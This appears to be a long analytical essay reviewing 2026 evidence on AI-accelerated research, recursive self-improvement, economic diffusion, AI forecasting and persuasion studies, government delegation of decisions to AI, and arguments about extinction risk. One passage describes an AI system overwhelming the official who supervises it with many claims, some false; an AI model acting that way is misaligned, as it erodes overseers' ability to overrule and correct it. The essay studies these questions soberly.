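In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. Anthropic also found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress.

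The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35. This is the bottleneck argument again. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now produces code faster than people can review it.

Other measures of the speedup vary widely. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves, assuming each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

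However, people are poor judges of this. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the 2026 survey. In another review from May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

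In November, METR published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase.

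This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter. It is newer than Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling, but it doesn't clearly overturn it. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. The evidence also depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Anthropic also redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for what happens next.

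OpenAI has published more detail about its agents' everyday work. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Research work at OpenAI | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

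The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. But OpenAI's specialists say the main ideas behind its newest models came mostly from people.

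All this extra work has had a much smaller effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while the research institute Epoch AI puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. That is about a sixth faster, a gain far below METR's estimate for Anthropic. The gap may reflect a real difference between the two companies or a difference in how the gains were measured.

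Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like OpenAI's discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon on real work is probably two or three hours, compared with 16 hours or more in METR's tests. He adds that the gap is widening. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks are now harder, the success rates understate progress.

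Agents also struggle to improve work that experts have already refined. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, and they made only small contributions. People had spent roughly 16 hours on each further 1 percent improvement, mostly on ideas that failed.

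The acceleration at Anthropic supports people who expected AI to speed up its own development over their rivals, who did not predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere near AI that improves itself, which now looks too confident. But AI research is not yet fully automated, and a feedback loop can speed up research without being strong enough to sustain itself.

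### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. The efficiency of AI training, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled every year, and so has the research effort that goes into improving it. From this, they conclude that research effort has to double for efficiency to double.

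Better training also makes the models more capable. When efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by a factor of at least 2.7, or roughly 15 percent per point.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold of 15 percent per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

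But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If each of the first 12 points had added 5 percent to productivity, each of the last four would have had to add about 22 percent to reach the same fourfold total, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Nobody knows how the gains were spread across the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising lately and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the estimate as very loose and a first draft.

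The speed of progress also can't establish whether AI self-improvement has become a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a ratio much like Chan and colleagues' r, and the loop amplifies itself if the ratio is above 1. Progress can be fast with a ratio below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. The ratio can also rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that a runaway process has started, and one could have been close even in earlier years, when the pace was ordinary.

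Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement might do little for the economy at first, because the narrow abilities that help to improve AI differ from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could become vastly better at optimising code while remaining mediocre at running a building site. They think acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

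### Firms, programmers and young workers

Use of AI is growing steadily outside the AI companies. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of American firms to use AI. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how deeply each firm relies on it.

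More large companies are expanding their use of AI, but most firms do not yet report an effect on profit or productivity. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August) that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

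AI is strongest in software, so the shortfall in results is most surprising there. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but their software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Downloads did not rise to match. With gains of that size, a programmer who used to make 100 changes to the code for every ten releases would now make 280 changes for 13 releases. The extra code may include work towards later products as well as code of little value.

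Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this pattern, since they expect the gains to shrink at each step between a capable tool and a changed business. So did economists who stress bottlenecks, including some who take explosive growth seriously. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the belief that a good enough model will quickly transform any industry it enters.

The effect on jobs is more disputed. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their Stanford study of young workers. They found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners.

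Critics point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before chatbots were useful to most firms. Beginners often suffer most when hiring slows. The original version of the study partly answered this objection by comparing jobs within the same firm, so a general cutback at one company could not explain the gap. But a firm might still cut its junior programmers for reasons other than AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be correct, since young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

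*AI 2027* predicted turmoil in the market for junior programmers by late 2026, so the Stanford result gives it some support. The result is also consistent with historical continuity, since mechanical looms ruined particular groups of workers too.

### American productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, gives these growth rates for American businesses outside farming:

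| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, and optimists could credit AI for some of the improvement. But the current period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and the yearly rate has fallen from 3.2 percent in 2024 even though AI has become much more capable. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but single quarters are a poor guide, since the bureau has just revised the previous quarter's rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

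These figures show no explosive growth, but few people expected any by 2026. They also can't be used to confirm the sceptics' forecasts. Acemoglu predicted a gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is far too small to detect in data that are revised by ten times that amount.

The share of output that goes to workers is more unusual, falling in the third quarter to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, in which the share would fall as machines replace people. The share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work, and economists have also blamed globalisation and the growing power of large firms.

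### How the forecasts have done

Kokotajlo got some social forecasts wrong in his 2021 essay about 2026, including that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into hostile ideological territories. But he was accurate about technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. This matters for the dispute over speed because it shows that someone could foresee several years of AI progress by extending trends.

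*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of its other predictions were on course. If progress continued at that rate, counting from April 2025, the events the scenario places in September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. The project graded its own predictions, but the result is more believable because it shows that they were too fast.

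Newer evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably finish grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at the overall pace of progress at Anthropic and Naam at everyday tasks at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor's main testable forecast, that 2027 will look much like 2025, can't be checked yet.

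### Why slow diffusion fits both views

People who expect continuity predicted weak productivity figures and regard them as a success for their view, but someone who expects a break in the 2030s would predict them too. For example, in one imaginary future, AI's contribution to yearly productivity growth rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year. In another, it starts smaller but doubles every year.

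| Year | Steady rise (percentage points) | Yearly doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 25.6 |

For the first four years, the two futures differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. American productivity growth changed by more than a point between 2023 and 2024, so nobody could use the national figures to tell which future was under way. By year ten, the economy in the second future has changed in kind, while the first has only had a good decade. But the doubling might stop in year five, once firms have automated the easy tasks, and the second future would then end up much like the first.

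Slow diffusion should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Someone might think today's weak figures were 95 percent likely if AI continues the Industrial Revolution, and 85 percent likely if it will bring a break later. If she began with even odds, the figures would move her to about 53 to 47 in favour of continuity. They should lower her confidence much more in any prediction that the economy would be transformed by now.

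## Whether collective decisions are passing to machines

Since growth figures might not show a loss of human control, better evidence comes from particular decisions, such as who wins a government contract, and from what happens when somebody disagrees with the machine. A city that uses AI to award building contracts could delegate the decision to three different degrees:

| Degree of delegation | What happens in the city |
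|---|---|
| AI advises | AI ranks the bids, and a committee picks the winner |
| AI decides, and people can overturn it | AI awards the contract, but a losing bidder can appeal to officials, who sometimes reverse the award |
| AI decides, and nobody can in practice overturn it | Officials may cancel an award on paper, but they can no longer spot a bad one or run a tender without the system |

Only the last would be a change in kind. Rulers have always taken advice, and people have long handed decisions to subordinates, formulas and machines they could overrule. A machine can act too fast for anyone to intervene and still be under human control. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and up again within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades.

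If the city's officials reverse only one award in a thousand, the AI may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking. The city could find out by slipping 20 deliberately bad awards into the next 1,000. The officials would have real power to overturn the AI's decisions if they caught 18 of the bad awards, but very little if they caught only one.

People have more reason to defer to AI if it can predict the results of a decision better than they can, or if it can talk them out of their objections. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted limits to both abilities. A reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes them as saying that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their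 own self-interest.

### Forecasting against trained people

The closest test of the first prediction comes from Metaculus, a website that scores people on how accurately they forecast events. Between January and April 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with ten bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities, on 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. It combined the forecasts within each team, for instance by taking the median probability on yes-or-no questions.

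The bots scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the people did better. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test couldn't establish which team was more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals each outscored every individual bot.

This result agrees with the prediction, since AI did not outperform a team of trained people, but it isn't an exact test. The questions covered business, health and sport as well as geopolitics, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver. The teams were also partly statistical, because Metaculus combined the separate forecasts afterwards.

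AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. Bots also came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th out of 551.

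The Cup matches the prediction less closely than the team contest does. People entered as individuals, they weren't necessarily the best forecasters, and many questions had nothing to do with geopolitics. The contest also lasted only four months, so it can't show how well AI forecasts events several years away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier.

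A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute cautioned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It cited research showing that teams consistently outperform individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also mainly about teams.

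Another weakness of the benchmark is that some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Entrants can see that price, and one that copied it would look like a skilled forecaster. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 entrants and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had followed the prices almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.994).

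The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far. The bots went from far behind to roughly level in about a year, and even a fraction of that improvement again would put them ahead. A clear AI win over a team of trained people who discuss their forecasts, on geopolitical questions that no database or market price can answer, would refute the prediction. Many forecasters think AI is weakest on such questions, according to an institute report quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

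A government choosing a policy also needs conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if it hired more police and what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought it still trailed the top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that hire more police might have more crime afterwards because they hired in response to rising crime, and a mayor who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that police cause crime.

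People are already buying AI forecasts as advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them and that Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government. Low prices may encourage delegation more than accuracy does. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A minister who could commission human forecasts for only a few large decisions a year could ask AI about every decision she makes.

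### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

AI is clearly more persuasive than trained people, at least by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed something neutral. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

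| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, were well placed to win. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

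The AI's lead in persuasion came from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

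In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral chat. The 18 professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

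These experiments meet half the conditions of Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. The human persuaders were trained, and AI clearly beat them, but the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing a survey answer isn't an action, and someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be doing what she wants. No persuader in the study talked anyone into giving up their savings or voting for a party that would harm them. The results therefore refute the broader claim that trained people can match AI in a written argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not make, but leave their prediction almost untested. Testing it ethically would be hard because a successful experiment would harm its participants.

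A voter persuaded by AI still casts her own vote, but AI changes who can influence her. A canvasser whose conversations last 14 minutes each could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day without a break. An AI system could hold as many as its owner could pay for and find willing participants for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to whoever has the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. In both cases people would gain the power, as they did from newspapers and television.

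Persuasion matters more directly to delegation when the AI is persuading the person who is supposed to supervise it. An official's right to overturn a decision is worth less if the system that made it can overwhelm her objection with 37 claims, some of them false. The experiments also suggest that a simple rule, requiring AI to defend its decisions in about 50 words and to wait before replying, might remove most of its persuasive advantage. Nobody has shown that this would work in an office, where the same official might argue with the same system every day.

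### Machines that draft a consensus

AI can also help people reach a decision together. The best-known experiment tested the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions should come from reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system put forward the one with the most support. The members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

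The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that represented the British population. The preference for the machine was modest, but it could serve thousands of groups at once, while a human mediator can handle only one.

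A larger trial followed in early 2025 in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's ideas more than a million times. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the results into themes. As in the British experiments, the AI output was only advisory, and officials could adopt the popular ideas or ignore them.

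Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, criticize the view of democracy behind much of this research, in which citizens have individual opinions that a better machine could collect and combine. They argue that people mostly form their political views as members of groups, such as unions, churches and parties, which bargain with one another for years. A party that loses an election gives up power because it expects a fair chance of winning later. An assembly that meets once and then dissolves can't offer that assurance, however good its final statement is.

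One of their examples is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Muslim centres, white churches, Black barbershops and childcare providers. It was preparing a campaign for new social programmes in 2022 when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim and rural members approved. An average of their opinions would have satisfied nobody. The coalition held together because its leaders had met regularly for years and learned to negotiate. In 2023 it helped pass the programmes through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

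The objection is a convincing reason not to replace parties and movements with a consensus machine. It is a weaker reason not to use one inside them, as Farrell and Han accept. They call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new" and think it might help groups with clashing interests find common ground. Their evidence comes mainly from groups that succeeded, and they acknowledge that strong civic groups in Germany helped the Nazis gain power.

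In their other example, a machine makes thousands of decisions while people keep the most important one. American hospitals rely on an algorithm to decide which patients are offered a donated kidney first. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for a decade about how much weight it should give to age, medical history and other factors. Few of them got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result. The algorithm is an ordinary formula rather than modern AI. It is at the second degree of delegation because it ranks patients automatically, but people chose the weights and can reconsider them.

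### Three governments that use AI

None of the government cases below comes near the last degree of delegation. But they may not be typical, because they are known only where governments announced them or journalists uncovered them.

In the most famous case, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a chatbot called Diella the rank of minister in September 2025 and a role in awarding public contracts, which he promised would become entirely free of corruption. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that he also said the government wasn't delegating final decisions to it. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake, and suggested the programmer.

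In practice, Diella helped citizens request public services online and had not yet begun work on bids for contracts, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a New York Times article from early 2026. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* found little progress by September. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

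Prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and put her under house arrest. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that no court had yet convicted anyone. There was also no sign that anyone had used Diella for fraud.

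A year after its appointment as procurement minister, Diella had not reached even the first degree of delegation. But the government had never named a person who was legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition took that question to the Constitutional Court. If Diella began to award contracts without such a person, a company that lost unfairly might have nobody to appeal to. A badly written law could then bring Albania to the last degree of delegation, even with ordinary software. The people who ran the software could also bias its rankings, so they might hold the power rather than the machine.

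In the United States, a team called the Department of Government Efficiency used AI in early 2025 to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June that the program read only the opening part of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 for possible cancellation. It also estimated the value of over 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer who wrote the program said he would never advise anyone to simply follow its recommendations. Veterans Affairs staff could reject them, and ProPublica could confirm about two dozen cancellations from the list at the time of its report.

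This was advice, and it was bad. Anyone who opened one of the smaller contracts could have seen that the value was wrong. Whether people catch such errors depends on how much time their managers decide to give them to look. A department can also sign a cancelled contract again, although by then the supplier may have dismissed its staff.

American officials have since used AI to write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer had told staff the rules needed only to be good enough. Officials have to approve each draft, the public can usually comment before a rule takes effect, and a court can strike it down afterwards. But if AI let the department write rules ten times faster, critics and judges would have ten times as many to examine, which could weaken these checks without any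 change in the law.

In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and officials who did the same work by hand got nearly identical results. Here too AI only advised, because officials could correct the tool's themes and ministers still chose the policy.

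Agreement on the main themes doesn't guarantee that the tool would pick out something rare. Suppose 12 of 2,000 people describe the same unusual injury, and the tool files their responses under "safety concerns" with hundreds of others. An official who reads only the summary can't overrule the tool on this point because she doesn't know about the injury. If her staff checked 100 responses at random, they would have about a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 12. Reading 400 would raise the chance to 93 percent, but that is a fifth of the reading the tool was supposed to save.

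## What evidence a forecast of catastrophe can use

People who predict that AI will transform society can cite farming and industry as precedents, and can check their forecasts against growth figures as governments publish them. Those who predict that AI will destroy humanity can do neither, because humans can't have gone extinct before and nobody would be left to confirm the forecast if it came true. They have to argue from indirect evidence, such as how long people have survived, how earlier predictions of doom turned out, what experts expect and how today's AI systems behave.

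### How far survival is evidence of safety

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could be. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−rt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, and at 1 in 87,000, about a one-in-ten chance. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits include undiscovered natural dangers, since earlier humans faced those too.

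Anyone who looks back must find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the length of the past is informative despite this survivorship bias. If human species typically died out within 1,000 years, a few might develop science first, but most of those would do so early and would look back on about a thousand years rather than 200,000.

This answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then look back on a long human past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science always takes that long. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so human development could apparently have been much faster.

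The bound doesn't apply to AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. The same formula shows how little a short record can rule out:

| Danger | Years people have survived it | Yearly risk that would have given them a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers | 200,000 | 0.001% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% |
| Chatbots since ChatGPT | 4 | 44% |

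By this standard, surviving four years with chatbots is evidence only against a yearly extinction risk above 44 percent. The superintelligent systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear don't exist yet, so people have no record of surviving them.

A human-made danger can be far greater than the natural ones without contradicting the record of human survival. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their upper bound on the natural risk, which is 1 in 14,000 a year. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5 percent risk from AI by 2070 works out at about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly fifteen times the same bound. The long human past is not evidence for or against his estimate.

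### Predictions of doom that failed

After the First World War, many educated Europeans expected the next war to end civilisation. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor collects their warnings in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, also thought unrestrained air warfare would wipe out civilisation and wanted to put civil aviation under international control. In a 1930 novel by Olaf Stapledon, poison gas kills everyone in Europe.

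Forecasters were right that bombers would destroy cities, but civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, a share similar to that killed in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to regain their pre-war populations.

Landau-Taylor regards the fear of AI as the latest in a long series of such predictions. The earlier ones failed for different reasons, though, and some of the failures are much better evidence than others:

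| Prediction | What happened | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will end European civilisation (1932) | War came, with heavy bombing, and civilisation survived | Forecasters greatly overestimated the damage |
| A nuclear war will kill everyone (1950s) | Nuclear powers have not fought one | Little about how bad such a war would be |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation in the 1970s (1968) | Food became more abundant | Forecasters underestimated how well people could adapt |
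| Pollution will make the Earth uninhabitable (1972) | Rich countries made industry clean up its waste | People can act in time, perhaps because of the warnings |

Baldwin's failed forecast is the most useful to sceptics, because the danger arrived but the predicted result didn't follow. It is evidence against the argument that AI is becoming more powerful and will therefore end civilisation, but much less so against a forecast like Carlsmith's, which sets out each step between a powerful AI system and a catastrophe. The interwar forecasters mostly skipped the equivalent steps in their own arguments.

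Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. He mainly objects that forecasters show a disaster is possible in principle and then leap to claiming it is coming soon. He doubts, for example, that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter", partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted. This is a better argument than counting failed predictions, because it tests a step in the reasoning behind the prediction.

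Counting failed predictions is a poor way to judge the risk of extinction, because a correct prediction would leave nobody to record it. Every list of predictions of extinction therefore contains only failures, whether the risk was high or low. Predictions of collapse don't have this problem, because survivors can record a collapse, as chroniclers did when the western Roman Empire fell.

Even a fair count of failed predictions wouldn't bring the probability that the next one is right close to zero. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who has seen n predictions fail and none succeed should give the next one a chance of 1 in n + 2. That chance would be about 8 percent after ten failures and about 2 percent after fifty. The rule treats the predictions as alike, so it gives at best a starting estimate.

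Forecasts of transformation have failed too. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

### Surveys and tournaments

History offers little guidance, so many people turn to expert opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. These answers predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025, when it published its *FAQ* on its methods.

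Small changes in wording changed the answers a good deal. Some researchers instead saw a version that named the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median estimate was 10 percent. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so the detail probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The researchers were no more consistent about dates. Together they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their date for a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automated was 2116.

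Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median of 25 percent for the period up to 2100. People who think the risk is tiny are unlikely to make a career of preventing it or to attend an event about it.

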